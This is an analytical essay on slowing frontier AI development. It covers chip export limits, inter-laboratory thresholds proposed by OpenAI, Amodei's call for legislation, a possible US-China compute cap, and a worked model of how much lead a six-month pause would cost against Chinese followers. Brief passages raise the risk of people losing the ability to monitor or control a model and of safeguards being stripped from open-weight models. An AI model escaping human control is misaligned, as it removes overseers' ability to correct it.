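Chips are the biggest obstacle to moving a frontier laboratory out of the United States. Most of the world's new AI compute goes to the United States. A laboratory that left would need a host country with enough power and data centres, and for some of the most likely hosts, such as the Gulf states, it would also need American export licences for the chips. Renting chips remotely is easier. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes how Chinese companies use the best American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. An American laboratory could likewise move its researchers abroad and keep using chips in the United States, but American regulators would still have authority over the chips.

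The rules would also have to cost enough to make moving worthwhile. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that they wouldn't come close. It equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If compliance used up 5% of a laboratory's compute, an invented but generous figure, the loss would be

log₁₀(1 / 0.95) × 12 to 24 months ≈ 0.3 to 0.5 months,

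or about one to two weeks. This calculation works for testing and paperwork. It doesn't work for a rule that forbids a training run or delays it by months, which is what the newest proposals have in mind.

### Limits agreed between laboratories

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold, the first of which would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

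They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(correct next token)).

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model scores lower. Anyone can calculate perplexity for an open-weight model, but for a closed one, outsiders have to trust the developer or get access. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which third parties can't check. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

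A common limit is attractive because no company loses ground to the others by observing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories have asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

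In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation rather than a voluntary agreement, though he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. According to Diario TI, he would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. He would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

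An agreement among American laboratories would have little effect on where they are based, since all of them would face the same limits, but it would leave out the companies that follow them. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September were all American (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI), and Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. A researcher who disliked the limits could join a company outside the agreement and, more importantly, Moonshot and DeepSeek could carry on as before.

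### Limits agreed between governments

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would leave laboratories few places to go to escape the limits, because most new AI compute goes to these two countries. The agreement could cap the compute for a single training run and track chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap. The cap would have to fall over time, because training methods improve each year and the same compute can then produce a more capable model.

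Such an agreement is still a long way off. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps in September towards an incident hotline with China and further cooperation, but a hotline doesn't limit what anyone may build. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". China's response to Amodei's first essay was hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes Global Times, which called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". Amodei proposes tighter chip controls alongside cooperation on safety, so Beijing can easily read him that way, even if he means both parts sincerely.

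### A pause with a four-month or a twelve-month lag

Until China joins an agreement, the followers' lag limits how long the leaders can stop. Suppose that every American frontier laboratory stops improving its models for six months. Let L be the followers' lag in months when the pause begins, P the length of the pause, and v the followers' speed during it, as a share of the frontier's earlier pace. The lead that remains at the end is

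L − v × P,

and the followers draw level after L / v months.

The followers would probably slow down, because they would have no new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It builds on an analysis by IFP, an American think tank, which reasons that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation wins back about half of it. On these figures, Chinese developers working alone would need about 13.5 months to cover a distance that the frontier used to cover in 6.5. Their speed would be

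v = 6.5 / 13.5 ≈ 0.5.

Half speed is probably the lower limit, since they could go on copying models that were already public.

| Lag at the start | Followers' speed | Lead after a six-month pause | Followers draw level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Full | −2 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | 1 month | 8 months |
| 12 months | Full | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | Half | 9 months | 24 months |

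If the leaders were four months ahead, they might end a six-month pause slightly ahead or two months behind, and they couldn't know which in advance. A government that insisted on staying ahead would have to end the pause within four months. If the lead were twelve months, the government could allow the full six months and keep at least half of it.

If the followers publish their weights, the last column also gives the time until anyone can download a model as capable as the ones the leaders had stopped to study, and strip out its safeguards. Four months may be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software. Even twelve months is too short to prepare for an engineered virus, if Amodei is right that this takes years.

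ChinaTalk adds about two months to the published lag to allow for unreleased American models. A four-month lag would then be six months, and followers who kept working at full speed would catch up with the leaders by the end of a six-month pause. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because AI now speeds up AI research, and followers with a strong open-weight model of their own might not slow down at all.

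Shorter delays use up less of the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 35% of a four-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month one. Because the other American laboratories didn't stop too, Anthropic risked losing more ground to them than to China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

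ChinaTalk also considers a policy under which laboratories keep developing new models but test them for longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. But the public and defenders like Hugging Face would also have to wait, and the laboratories would hold stronger models internally for longer, which would not reduce the danger of losing control of one before release.
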